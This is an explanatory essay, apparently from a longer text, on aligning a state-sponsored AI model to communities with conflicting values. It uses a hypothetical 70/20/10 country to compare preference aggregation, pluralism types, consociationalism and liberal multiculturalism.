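# Aligning one national AI model to communities with conflicting values

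## The problem: one model, several communities

A national model, or sovereign model, is a language model that a state builds or sponsors to serve its whole population. Several states that now have one are plural societies, meaning that their ethnic, religious or linguistic communities have lasting differences in values and institutions. Aligning a model means training it to act according to human intentions and values. In a plural society, communities disagree about what a good answer is, so developers have no single set of values to align the model with.

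A hypothetical country has three religious communities: a majority with 70 per cent of the population, a coastal community with 20 per cent and a hill community with 10 per cent. Each has its own marriage and inheritance customs. The government has just released a national AI model, and three people write to the model.

- **The marriage request.** A man from the hill community asks whether he should marry a woman from the majority, and how to go about it.
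- **The inheritance request.** A daughter in the coastal community asks whether it is fair that she inherits half her brother's share, as coastal custom provides.
- **The history request.** A teacher asks for a lesson on the country's founding, which the majority celebrates as a liberation and the coastal community remembers as the end of its self-rule.

Declining all three would be little help to anyone, because the man would still need to know which office to visit and the teacher would still have a class to teach.

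### Why governments want their own model

In *Buy versus Build an LLM*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) define government models broadly, including those built by a ministry, a state-backed research body, or a private firm over which the state has enough leverage to put national objectives first. AI Singapore, a state-backed body, developed Singapore's SEA-LION, which covers languages from across Southeast Asia. The conglomerate YTL developed Malaysia's ILMU with Universiti Malaya, and a Swiss team trained Apertus on a publicly funded supercomputer.

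Countries build national models for several reasons. Singapore mainly wanted people who knew how to train them, and its second concern was sending sensitive material through foreign services. AI Singapore's *SEA-LION Inspires Community to Build AI Solutions That Solve Real-World Challenges* adds the aim of better representing the region's languages and cultures. Law is another reason, since a model trained mostly on foreign text may describe a foreign statute as if it applied at home.

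Control over norms is the motive that matters most for the three requests. Lu and colleagues argue that a government that relies on a foreign company's model may give up its say over the treatment of history and national identity. Delegates from more than 100 countries took a similar position in a declaration they adopted in Bangkok in February 2026. It calls for countries to own the development of models so that these reflect a nation's "languages, cultures, and values", David Lam reports in Fulcrum's *Advancing Southeast Asia’s AI Future Through Sovereign AI Models*.

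That wording passes over disagreement inside the nation, as earlier nation-building often did. The Carnegie Endowment's *Speaking in Code* (2025) places the Southeast Asian models in the context of decades of language policy that governments used to consolidate national identities. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that we should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what must be given up for it, and that this is a matter of governance more than of engineering. A national model is officially meant to be aligned for everyone in the nation, but it is hard to decide what it should do when people disagree.

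Neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires people to use its model for everything, which lowers the stakes. A citizen who dislikes the answers can use a commercial chatbot instead. But the developers of Indonesia's Sahabat-AI, which is based on SEA-LION, are already working with the government on a platform for citizen services, where users may not have that choice.

### Where values enter, and who decides

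In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. The developer picks the sources and the filters. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes filters that drop web pages by domain name or by a list of toxic words, and a popular English collection that draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and American news. Most people whose writing ends up in such collections never agreed to it. Adapting an existing open model is cheaper for a state, but it leaves nearly all of these decisions to a foreign company. AI Singapore trained the first SEA-LION from scratch but started later versions from other developers' models.

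Next, the model learns to imitate examples that pair a request with a good reply. Whoever writes or selects the examples makes the value choices at this stage, and another company's model often writes them. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this step on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models. The models answered 550 value-laden questions at intervals during training, and GPT-4o labeled each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. The examples quickly set the models' stances. On immigration, one small Llama model's probability of a neutral reply rose by 38 percentage points when the examples came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5. With Alpaca, a synthetic set of task instructions, the probability of a neutral reply hardly changed, while that of a supporting reply rose by 15 points. Both datasets are meant to teach models to follow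 instructions, so a team could choose either without considering how it would affect the model's stance on immigration.

Developers then collect preference data, which records people's judgments about which of two answers is better. They use this data to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score, and they train the main model to produce answers that score higher. The developer, or the client who commissions the work, chooses the judges and writes their instructions. The group of judges can be very small, and Ziems and colleagues report that Peking University built one safety dataset with 28 in-house annotators. It can also be large but unbalanced, as in a volunteer project with more than 13,000 contributors, 89 per cent of them male.

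Developers have to combine many judges' preferences into one training target, and the procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule. A team uses such a rule even if it never discusses the choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that the standard method amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option points for every rival a voter ranks below it.

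The base model also affects the reward model, because developers make a reward model by training a language model further. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading reward models by having each one score every word in its vocabulary as a reply to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Google's Gemma favoured words like "Love", while those built on Meta's Llama leaned more towards words like "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data. One-word replies are a limited measure of values, and the effect was medium-sized. Still, SEA-LION comes in both Llama and Gemma versions, and a developer who chooses between them on cost and speed is probably making a small choice about values too.

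Some developers replace much of the human judging with a judge model, which is a language model that scores answers against a charter, a written list of principles often called a constitution. Ziems and colleagues point out that this shifts power from the annotators to the people who write the charter and instruct the judge model. Anthropic's 2022 charter drew on the United Nations' declaration of human rights and similar texts, but not every community reasons from individual rights. Apertus also has a charter.

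Once training ends, the operator can still steer the model through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precede every conversation. *Position is Power* (2025) describes an order of precedence in which the developer's instructions come first, then the deploying organisation's, then the user's. Users see little of this. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026), which analyses 1,309 real system prompts and a survey of 109 users, finds that users want a say in these instructions and have none. System prompts can have a large effect. In tests for *Value Leakage* (2026), the public system prompt of the Claude chat service more than halved the share of biased answers from Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. However, *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) cites evidence that models do not always act on the values in a prompt.

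Finally, an operator may add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Whoever defines its categories decides what counts as an insult to a religion. If the definition covers any doubt about coastal inheritance custom, the daughter gets no answer, regardless of how the main model was trained.

### What averaging does to 70, 20 and 10

Suppose the government recruits judges for the preference step in exact proportion to the population. On the inheritance request, the majority's judges favour an answer in which all children inherit equally. The coastal judges favour one that defends the brother's larger share by his duty to support the family, and the hill judges favour one that leaves the division to the family. If each answer's score is the share of judges who like it best, the scores are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Training raises the score, so a model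 with nothing to restrain it ends up giving the first answer every time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with a 51 to 49 split, in which the model ends up disregarding the preference of the 49 per cent.

Developers do apply a restraint, a penalty for straying from the model as it was before this step. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out how much it helps. At the optimum, the probability of an answer *y* is

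$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot p(y)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability before this training, $p(y)$ is the share of people who like it best, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. Developers usually set $\beta$ between 0.01 and 0.1, so the formula raises each share to the tenth power or higher. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the three answers equal chances, the result is this:

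| Answer | Share of population | Share to the tenth power | Frequency in the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares (majority) | 70% | 0.028 | 99.9996% |
| Larger share for the brother (coastal) | 20% | 0.0000001 | about 1 in 276,000 |
| The family decides (hill) | 10% | 0.0000000001 | about 1 in 282 million |

So even a perfectly representative panel produces a model that almost always gives the majority's answer. The model's starting point barely matters: if it had initially favoured the coastal answer over the majority's by a hundred to one, it would still end up giving the majority's answer about 2,760 times as often as the coastal one.

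This is the result of ideal training, in which the reward model fits the judges exactly, and real training can stop well short of it. Bhatia and colleagues found that training on two popular preference datasets hardly shifted the stances a model had learned from the example answers. The better and worse answers in those datasets differ mostly in style, so there is little disagreement about values for training to amplify. When the researchers wrote pairs that did clash in values, the outcome depended on the algorithm. DPO, a common method, strongly amplified a stance the model already leaned towards, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. PPO, another method, changed almost nothing at its usual settings.

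A team that uses off-the-shelf preference data therefore probably gets a model with the values of its example answers, and mostly avoids the danger described in the table above. A government that collects judgments on marriage and inheritance to teach national values is more exposed to that danger, because its data contains the clashing pairs that off-the-shelf datasets lack.

There is also direct evidence of narrowing, though from older models. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) compared survey answers from Japan, the United States and Germany with models' answers before and after alignment. Every model was further from all three populations after alignment. For one Gemma model, the distance from the Japanese answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where zero means a perfect match. The survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also describes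 majority views becoming more dominant as optimisation gets stronger.

### Three kinds of pluralism

To fix this, Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts so that developers can adjust the variety of answers separately. At one setting, again with a neutral starting model, the answers come out in the proportions 70, 20 and 10. The daughter then gets an answer drawn at random in those proportions. Whether that is an improvement depends on how a model should handle disagreement. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three possibilities that researchers still use.

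*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views a public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for advice. Of the three requests, it suits the history lesson best, because the pupils need to hear both memories of the founding. It also suits the daughter's question about fairness, at least as a start. But one of their tests for a reasonable answer is whether a significant part of the population agrees with it, and a cut-off at 15 per cent would remove the hill community's view from every answer.

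*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) presents a way to train even a single small model to reply like this, so technique is probably not the main obstacle. Evidence is scarcer. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sorted 29 studies by the kind of pluralism they pursue and whose views they measure it against. They found no Overton study that measured pluralism against the views of particular countries or groups within a population.

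*Steerable pluralism* means adapting faithfully to a chosen viewpoint. It suits the marriage request because the steps the man has to take depend on which religious rules, if any, he wants to follow, and he can tell the system which. The choice has to be his. If the system guesses his community from his surname and replies with its clergy's opinion, it may give him the viewpoint he was trying to escape. Sorensen and colleagues also warn that broad labels invite stereotypes, and "hill community" is a very broad label.

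*Distributional pluralism* means matching the population's distribution of answers, as the repaired training does. Sorensen and colleagues intend it for uses such as simulating a population or piloting a survey. It isn't a suitable way to answer any of the three requests. It comes closest for the inheritance request, if the model reports how opinion divides in the country and within the coastal community instead of drawing one opinion at random.

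Distributional pluralism is more useful as a test of a finished model, and even then a national average can mislead. Wu and Bodhwani give an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still matches the national average of 50 per cent.

### Conflicts of fact, of symbol and of norm

Part of the disagreement in the three requests is about facts rather than values. Evidence could in principle settle whether the civil registry accepts a mixed marriage, what share the inheritance statute gives a daughter, and how many people fled in the year of the founding. Seventy per cent of judges can be wrong about any of these, so a vote is the wrong way to answer them. A balanced list of opinions is also wrong, because a model that applied Overton pluralism to questions of law would mislead the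 man about his marriage.

A conflict of symbol is about whose names, dates, heroes and languages represent the country. The teacher's lesson can get every date right and still offend the coastal pupils by using the word "liberation" in its title. Historical records can't settle what the title should be, but compromise is often easy because a lesson can give two names for one event and explain who uses each.

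A conflict of norm is about what people ought to do, or which rule ought to govern them. Compromise is harder in these conflicts. An answer can set out several views of fair inheritance, but the family divides the estate only once, and if the daughter asks whether she should challenge the division, any useful advice favors one of those views.

Most real requests mix these kinds. The marriage request involves both a question of fact (what the law allows) and a question of norm (whether he should do it), while the history request involves fact and symbol. Developers can go wrong by confusing them. If they treat a norm as a fact, the model tells the daughter what coastal custom provides as though that answered her question about fairness. The model may also present a well-documented expulsion as one community's "perspective" if developers treat a fact as a symbol.

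### Three answers from political theory

Political theorists were debating how countries whose communities hold conflicting values should govern themselves long before language models existed. Three of their positions can be translated fairly directly into instructions for a model.

Consociationalism is a system of government in which a country's communities share power, and each has autonomy and a veto. A consociational AI model would answer questions about marriage and inheritance using rules that each community's representatives had written for their own members. It would give a common account of the country's founding only where all the communities had agreed to it.

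Liberal multiculturalism holds that a state owes minorities group-specific rights, limited by each member's freedom. A model based on this view would not let the majority's judgment override coastal customs or the coastal memory of the founding. It would also tell the daughter what she can do if she rejects those customs.

Civic integration is the view that citizens of every community should share one public culture of political principles, and usually a language. A model built on this view would base its answers to all three people on the same constitution, civil law and common history, and treat religious rules as something citizens may follow in private.

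## Consociationalism: sharing control among communities

The political scientist Arend Lijphart developed consociational theory in the 1960s to explain how a country can stay democratic when its minorities would not accept simple majority rule. He drew mainly on the Netherlands, Belgium, Switzerland and Austria. Religion and class had divided Dutch people into separate communities for life, yet the leaders of these communities governed together. In *The Evolution of Consociational Theory and Consociational Practices, 1965-2000* (2002), Lijphart credits the economist Arthur Lewis with first describing such a system. Lewis had advised several West African governments, and in 1965 he argued that the region's ethnically divided countries needed broad coalitions, proportional elections and autonomy for each group, though he cited no country that already worked this way.

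### Four devices, and what they would mean for a model

*The Puzzle of Indian Democracy* (Lijphart, 1996) describes four devices that consociational countries share. Lijphart and the other power-sharing scholars discussed here write about states, not language models, so applying these devices to a national model is an extrapolation, and some apply better than others.

In a *grand coalition*, representatives of every major community govern together, usually in a cabinet, as in Austria after 1945. Belgium requires equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, and the Dutch often relied on councils whose influence went well beyond their formal advisory role. For a national model, the closest equivalent to a cabinet is the body that writes a charter like the one behind Apertus. The majority, the coastal community and the hill community would all need members on it, with the power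 to approve the text, not just comment on it. The same body would have to approve the system prompt and the guard model's categories, because whoever controls those can undo much of the charter's effect.

*Segmental autonomy* means that each community runs its own cultural affairs. It can mean federal borders that follow language, schools that minorities run with public money, or separate personal laws on marriage, divorce, adoption and inheritance. India has all of these. A developer could give each community its own version of the model, and Malaysia already has a separate Islamic model. It would cost less to keep one model and let each community write its own chapter of the charter, which applies when a user chooses it. Lijphart stresses that the right to run a school means little without full state funding, and the right to write a chapter also means little without funding. The hill community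 probably couldn't afford to pay annotators or collect text in its own language.

*Proportionality* means dividing seats, public jobs and public funds among communities according to their size. Of the consociational devices, it is the least suited to training an AI model, where the obvious equivalent is to apportion annotators and training data by population. Members of a parliament can bargain after the election, but training on scores from a proportional panel can nearly erase the minorities' answers, as in the earlier example.

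Giving a minority extra places on an annotator panel can still leave its answer rare. Burundi is about 85 per cent Hutu and 14 per cent Tutsi, and its constitution gives the Tutsi 40 per cent of the seats in the National Assembly (Stojanović 2018, *Political marginalization of “Others” in consociational regimes*). Suppose each group backs a different answer, and training follows the earlier formula with a neutral starting model and $\beta = 0.1$. If annotators are chosen in proportion to population, the model gives the majority's answer about 68 million times as often as the minority's. With a 60 to 40 panel, the ratio falls to $(0.6/0.4)^{10}$, or about 58 to one. To avoid this, a consociational developer would have to use equal panels, train a separate reward model for each community, or change the aggregation rule.

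The *mutual veto* lets a minority block decisions that threaten its vital interests. It is usually an informal understanding. In 1965, for example, India's government agreed not to make Hindi the only official language without the approval of the main regions that speak other languages. Countries where minorities face a solid majority, such as Belgium and Cyprus, write the veto into the constitution, and a country with a 70 per cent majority would need to do the same in its charter. It could list the topics, such as family law, worship and the founding, on which a principle takes effect only if all three communities approve it. (The proportional veto core, an idea from voting theory, instead gives groups blocking power in proportion to their size.)

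When a community vetoes a bill in parliament, the old law stands, but when it vetoes a principle in a charter, the model still answers questions on the subject, with whatever stance it picked up from pretraining text and example answers. That stance may suit the community even less than the principle it vetoed. So the charter's drafters would have to agree in advance on a default for subjects where they can't agree on a principle.

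### The three requests

Suppose the communities settle on a shared charter for civil law and common history, while each writes its own chapter on family life.

The model gives the man from the hill community the hill chapter's guidance on marrying outside the community. He also needs the shared charter's account of what the civil registry requires, and the majority's chapter, because the woman's family may have its own requirements. If he asks whether he *should* marry her, the model reports what the hill representatives advise and attributes the advice to them. If each chapter requires the children to be raised in its own community's religion, the model has no principle for choosing between them, because autonomy works by sorting people into communities and this couple belongs to two.

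The model gives the daughter the coastal chapter's defence of her brother's larger share. Under the shared charter, it also tells her what the inheritance statute provides. Some coastal women reject the custom, but the model presents their views only if the coastal representatives chose to include them.

The teacher gets a short common account that all three communities have approved, probably under a neutral title, followed by the majority's and the coastal community's memories of the founding, each in words that community chose. This is a good answer, perhaps the best consociationalism gives to any of the three. The danger is that the veto could extend to facts. The majority might block any mention of how many people fled in the year of the founding, on the grounds that its reputation is a vital interest. A consociational charter would need to exempt well-documented facts from the veto,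 and the communities would have to accept some court or panel of historians to decide which facts those are.

### Would the majority agree to share?

In *Consensus and Consensus Democracy* (1998), Lijphart lists eleven countries whose leaders decided to share power between 1840 and 1994, mostly amid actual or threatened violence. Only South Africa's leaders drew on an earlier agreement. Colombia's peacemakers in 1958, for example, knew nothing of the Dutch settlement of 1917 or the Lebanese pact of 1943. Lijphart concludes that leaders kept reinventing power-sharing because it was the rational choice in their circumstances.

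A list of countries that adopted power-sharing leaves out those that faced similar conflicts and did not. Horowitz (2014), in *Ethnic Power Sharing*, counts 78 countries that had at least one serious ethnic conflict between 1980 and 2010, in the regions where such conflicts are most intense. Even by a generous definition, only about 20 of them adopted power-sharing in central government, and nine of those arrangements lasted more than five years. His main explanation is that majorities want majority rule and minorities want guarantees against it. A majority therefore accepts consociational terms only when it is temporarily weak, and may abandon them when it recovers.

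Lijphart's own theory leads to a similar prediction. He names nine conditions that favour power-sharing. The most important is that no community forms a solid majority, followed by the absence of large economic gaps between communities. It also helps if the communities are few, similar in size and geographically concentrated, and if the country has a small population, a common external threat, a shared national loyalty and a tradition of compromise. The hypothetical country has only three communities, and the coastal and hill minorities presumably live in their own regions. But one community makes up 70 per cent of the population, so the country fails the most important condition. Lijphart blames the same obstacle for the collapse of power-sharing in Cyprus in 1963, three years after it began. He thought India avoided this problem, although about 83 per cent of Indians were Hindu, because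 language, caste and sect divided Hindus too deeply for them to act as one political majority.

A majority that prefers to rule alone can keep the peace for a time. The political scientist Ian Lustick called this arrangement "control", and Lijphart added it to his theory but doubted that it was democratic or would last. Northern Ireland was peaceful under this arrangement for four decades, until violence broke out in the late 1960s. An AI model that gives everyone the majority's answer is a mild version of control.

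Still, the majority would give up less by sharing a charter than by sharing a cabinet. It would keep its own chapter on family life and mainly lose the power to write the other communities' chapters. A majority seems more likely to accept a shared charter than a veto over the budget, though the government in the example has already released its model and is under no pressure to renegotiate.

### Deadlock, and a different way to share power

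Horowitz argues that once communities have vetoes, each can block the others' demands, and government stalls on the questions the agreement was supposed to settle. Northern Ireland's 1998 agreement generally helped keep the peace but failed to resolve contentious issues that it had marked for resolution. Such systems are also hard to leave, because minorities fear any alternative more than they dislike the stalemate, and foreign governments that sponsored the deal often defend it.

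A charter could stall in the same way. If the coastal representatives block every revision to the section on inheritance, each new version of the model will be trained on the old text, even as coastal families change how they pass on property. The old text might then slow that change, because the model would repeat it to every daughter who asked what she could inherit. In *Democracy, ethnoicracy and consociational demoicracy*, Stojanović (2019) similarly argues that ethnic quotas in states tend to entrench the divisions they are meant to manage.

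Lijphart replies that critics greatly exaggerate the problem. He finds that consensus democracies, a broader category he developed from his work on consociationalism, do about as well as majoritarian ones on growth, inflation, unemployment and public order. This only partly answers the critics, because his comparison covers stable democracies and so leaves out failures like Cyprus. He adds that consociational systems can change, and that Austria and the Netherlands moved away from power-sharing after the mid-1960s. Horowitz objects that those countries were divided by religion and class, and that these divisions weakened as people became more secular and moved into white-collar jobs. He doesn't expect ethnic divisions to weaken in the same way. Lijphart partly agrees, because he thinks countries need power-sharing for longer when their divisions are ethnic or linguistic.

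Belgium coped with deadlock by moving more and more powers from the central government to its regions. If a charter stalled, its shared text would probably shrink similarly and its community chapters grow, until the country effectively had three models.

Horowitz discusses an alternative called centripetalism, which gives politicians a reason to seek support outside their own community. Since 1978, for example, a candidate has needed support across two-thirds of Nigeria's states to win the presidency. Malaysia's governing Alliance began in the 1950s because the leading Malay party needed Chinese votes. Lijphart classifies Malaysia as consociational, but Horowitz considers this a mistake because the country had no grand coalition, minority veto or proportionality.

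A centripetal developer would need only one model and one charter, and would build the incentive into the aggregation rule. Training might reward an answer only if it had a set level of support from judges in at least two of the three communities. On the inheritance request, both "your brother deserves more" and "the custom is unjust" would probably fail. An answer that explained the custom, set out the daughter's legal options and told her where to get advice might pass. That answer looks more useful to her than one based on the coastal chapter.

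The majority can gradually rig centripetal rules, too. In Malaysia, successive changes to the electoral map packed Chinese voters into large constituencies and increased the weight of Malay votes. A developer could similarly rig a panel of judges without breaking the rule. If it split the majority's judges into four regional groups, those four would make up two-thirds of the six groups, and an answer could pass without any support from the coast or the hills.

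### Who speaks for a community?

In the 1985 Shah Bano case, India's Supreme Court upheld a divorced Muslim woman's right to financial support from her former husband and called for a single civil code to replace the separate personal laws. Many Muslims saw this as an attack on their autonomy. In 1986 the government passed a law that reversed the judgment, largely as the Muslim Personal Law Board wanted. Critics called it "a primitive anti-woman bill". Lijphart presents it as the one clear case in which an Indian minority used its veto.

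The veto worked by the theory's standards, but it overrode a ruling in favour of a member of the community it protected. The coastal daughter is in a similar position, because her community's representatives wrote the answer she receives and she may have had no say in choosing them. Lijphart acknowledges that leaders share power more easily when their followers are "relatively passive and deferential", as the Dutch once were, but someone who privately asks a chatbot whether her inheritance is fair is not very deferential.

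A defender can reply that autonomy would still allow coastal people to elect the writers of their chapter instead of leaving it to clergy or elders. Some places could be reserved for women, as Burundi reserves at least 30 per cent of the seats in its National Assembly. Lijphart also notes that many critics of the 1986 law objected to its particular provisions, not to separate personal laws as such, so a fairer procedure might have satisfied them. Elections would make the coastal chapter more representative, but they wouldn't help the daughter if most coastal voters, including most women, supported the custom.

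### People outside the recognised groups

The hypothetical country's three communities make up exactly 100 per cent of its population, as they would in a census that let people choose only from those three. Any real country also has smaller minorities, immigrants, children of mixed marriages and people who refuse an ethnic or religious label. If the man from the hill community marries, his children may be in one of these groups.

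Stojanović calls these people "Others" and examines their position in six systems that share power among named groups: Belgium, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Burundi, Lebanon, Northern Ireland and the Italian province of South Tyrol. Their disadvantages range from mild to severe. Members of Northern Ireland's Assembly can register as "other", but their votes count for less on key decisions, which need the support of both unionists and nationalists. In South Tyrol, Alex Langer led a movement of people who refused to declare a language group in the census. He lost his teaching post in 1981, and in 1995 the authorities barred him from running for mayor of the provincial capital.

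Bosnia is the best-known case. The Dayton agreement, which ended its war in 1995, recognised Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples" and reserved the presidency and the second chamber of parliament for them. Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, could not stand for either, so they took the state to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled for them in *Sejdić and Finci v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2009). The court accepted that the exclusion had served a legitimate aim, restoring peace. But it noted that the country had made progress since the war and that power could be shared without shutting other communities out entirely. It therefore found that continuing to bar the two men from the second chamber had no objective and reasonable justification and amounted to discrimination.

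In a second case, in 2014, the court held that Azra Zornić, who declared herself simply a citizen of Bosnia and Herzegovina, must be able to stand whatever her reasons for refusing an ethnic label. This meant the exclusion could not be excused on the grounds that Others were free to declare themselves Bosniak, Croat or Serb just to run. Anyone who saw the harm as small could also point out that Others made up 3.7 per cent of the population in the 2013 census, that they could run for the first chamber and for local office, and that a man of Jewish background had been foreign minister. Bosnia's politicians were slow to respond, and in 2016 Minority Rights Group International still described the authorities as reluctant to carry out the 2009 ruling.

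Christopher McCrudden and Brendan O'Leary, who defend consociationalism, reply with a warning that if courts strike down such agreements, negotiators will have less room to end the next war. Their argument has force where a ceasefire depends on excluding a few people from office. But a charter for a language model doesn't end a war, so a government would find it much harder to justify giving Others no seat on the drafting body, no annotators and no chapter that fits them.

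### Named groups or self-chosen groups

Scholars distinguish two types of power-sharing. In a *corporate* consociation, the law names the groups in advance and assigns people to them, usually by descent, language or religion. In a *liberal* consociation, groups of any kind, ethnic or not, form through elections and receive power according to the votes they win. As Stojanović recounts, Lijphart came to prefer the liberal type. He saw seven advantages in it, including fair treatment of people who reject communal politics. Its one real drawback, in his view, is that it can't give a minority more than its proportional share.

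The choice affects how a developer recruits annotators. Under the corporate approach, the developer sets a quota for each community and asks every annotator to declare which community they belong to. It can then recruit extra hill annotators, train a separate reward model on their judgments and measure where they disagree with the majority. But someone with a coastal father and a majority mother has to choose one community, and people may choose whichever gives them an advantage. In Burundi, some Hutu politicians have run as Tutsi to take advantage of the quota, and the law could not stop them even though most people knew they were Hutu. A developer who hires annotators online would find it harder to check such declarations than neighbours in a Burundian village do.

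A liberal developer would recruit annotators widely without asking which community they belong to. Annotators could propose competing lists of principles and vote on them, and each list would send delegates to the charter body in proportion to its votes. The lists might follow communal lines, or there might be one for secular people on the coast and another for women from all three communities. The hill community would have no guaranteed place on the body, and with at most a tenth of the votes, it could easily lose every dispute.

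South Tyrol's current rules could serve as a compromise. Since 2005 the province has used an anonymous census to determine the size of each group, and only people who want to use a quota need to make a personal declaration. They can also affiliate with a group without claiming to belong to it. A developer could copy these rules and also reserve a share of places for people who choose no group, which South Tyrol does not do. The anonymous census would determine that share, which might be large. In a 2014 survey in Northern Ireland, 40 per cent of respondents said they were neither unionist nor nationalist, compared with 32 per cent who said they were unionist and 25 per cent nationalist.

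## Liberal multiculturalism: group rights limited by individual freedom

Consociationalism protects communities from each other, but it leaves the coastal daughter with whatever her own community's representatives wrote. Liberal multiculturalists start from the individual member instead. They ask what a person needs in order to live freely, and argue that a secure culture is part of the answer. The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka gave this view its best-known form in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995). In outline, his argument has six steps:

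1. Liberals value people's freedom to decide how to live and to change their minds later.
2. Nobody makes these choices in a vacuum. People find their options, and learn what those options mean, within a "societal culture". This is a set of institutions and practices, usually with a shared language and territory, that covers schooling, work, religion and family life.
3. Most people are deeply attached to the culture they grew up in. Some leave it, just as some take a vow of poverty, but a state shouldn't demand either.
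4. A state cannot be neutral between cultures. It has to choose the language of its schools and courts, its public holidays and its internal borders, and it usually chooses what suits the majority.
5. Members of minority cultures therefore pay to keep something that members of the majority get for free, and they did not choose to be in that position.
6. Equality requires the state to compensate people for disadvantages they did not choose. It therefore owes these minorities rights such as self-government and public services in their own language.

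Because the argument starts from freedom, it can't justify rights that a community uses to take freedom away from its own members.

The third step is probably the weakest. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron objected that many people live happily with fragments of several cultures and don't need a single secure one. Kymlicka replied that an American who reads German folk tales and eats Chinese food still does so within one English-speaking societal culture. His reply seems right about language, but less so about religion or family customs, which people often mix.

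In *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, Kymlicka (1998) identifies three areas in which ordinary human rights fail to protect national minorities: migration into the minority's region, changes to the borders or powers of its local government, and language policy. A model could therefore comply with a charter based only on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and still work well in just one of the country's languages.

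### External protections and internal restrictions

Kymlicka distinguishes two things a community might want from group rights: external protections, which shield it from the decisions of the wider society, and internal restrictions, which let it limit the freedom of its own members. He defends many external protections but rejects internal restrictions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, Quebec's limits on the use of English restrict outsiders, while a rule of the Santa Clara Pueblo, a Native American community, excludes the children of women who marry outside the group.

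Some claims that a national model's developer might receive are easy to sort in this way, and others are not:

| Claim | Kind | Liberal multicultural response |
|---|---|---|
| The coastal council wants answers in its language to be as good as those in the majority's | External protection | Agree |
| Hill elders want a veto over outside firms' use of recordings of hill songs | External protection | Agree |
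| Coastal clergy want the model to withhold the inheritance statute from coastal women | Internal restriction | Refuse |
| A coastal father wants help writing a threat to shun his daughter if she goes to court | Internal restriction | Refuse |
| A hill school wants a version of the model that teaches the hill religion's view of marriage | Possibly both | Agree, if pupils can also use the ordinary version |

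Kymlicka also distinguishes immigrants from national minorities, which had their own institutions on their own territory before the larger state absorbed them. Patten and Kymlicka (2003) explain in *Language Rights and Political Theory* that national minorities in the West usually want official status for their language and some self-government. Immigrants rarely ask for either and generally expect to learn the dominant language. Kymlicka thinks this difference is mostly fair, because immigrants chose to leave the society where their culture was secure. He thinks the state owes them fair terms of integration, such as exemptions from dress codes that conflict with their religion. This account fits refugees badly, since they did not choose to leave.

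The coastal community lost its self-rule when the country was founded, so it is clearly a national minority. It would have a claim to a model that works fully in its language, while a worker who arrived last year would have a weaker claim. Training data tends to produce the opposite result, because models are usually best at the languages with the most text. An immigrant who speaks Spanish may get better answers than a hill villager whose family has been there for centuries. Making the Spanish answers worse would help nobody, but Kymlicka's distinction suggests that the developer should spend its next money for language work on the hill community.

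### A model needs a language but not a religion

The fourth step, that a state cannot be neutral, is much stronger for language than for religion. Brubaker (2012), in *Language, religion and the politics of difference*, points out that a state has to run its courts, schools and offices in some language, but that public life can in principle do without religion. Patten (2001), in *Political Theory and Language Policy*, uses the same point to argue that a state can't treat languages as liberals treat churches, by sponsoring none of them.

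A model, too, must answer the daughter in some language, but it can explain coastal inheritance custom without assuming that the coastal religion is true. It still can't be completely neutral. Brubaker points to the Christian calendar and the Sunday day of rest as traces of religion in states that consider themselves secular, and a model planning someone's week may well leave Sunday free without being asked.

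Religion also differs from language in that, in Brubaker's account, organised religions often have authorities and binding rules, especially about gender and the family, whereas a language is a means of communication with few norms of its own. Jewish and Islamic law, for example, regulate marriage, divorce and inheritance. A developer can therefore improve the model's answers in the coastal language without taking a position on how coastal families should live. But if the developer writes coastal religious rules into the charter, it has to decide what happens to members who reject them.

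Brubaker finds that minority languages also depend more on the state than religions do. Parents pass on a religion without much public help, but a language needs years of expensive schooling, and even that may not be enough. The Swedish-speaking minority in Finland and the Hungarian-speaking minority in Romania are both shrinking despite having full school systems. This gives a coastal-language dataset a better claim to public money than a collection of coastal sermons, unless the sermons are the best available text in the language.

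How good the model has to be in a minority language depends on which interests the language serves. Patten identifies three interests that people have in public use of their language: understanding what officials tell them, receiving a sign of respect, and helping their language community survive. If only the first mattered, a bilingual hill villager would have little reason to complain about having to use the majority-language model. The other two are reasons to provide fluent answers in the hill language even for people who don't strictly need them. A public office can afford staff for only a few languages, but one model can handle dozens, so a government has less excuse for leaving a language out. If a language has too little text for equal quality to be possible, the developer could at least set a minimum standard for questions about law and health, and publish the gap in quality for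 everything else.

### Te Hiku Media's licence for Māori speech data

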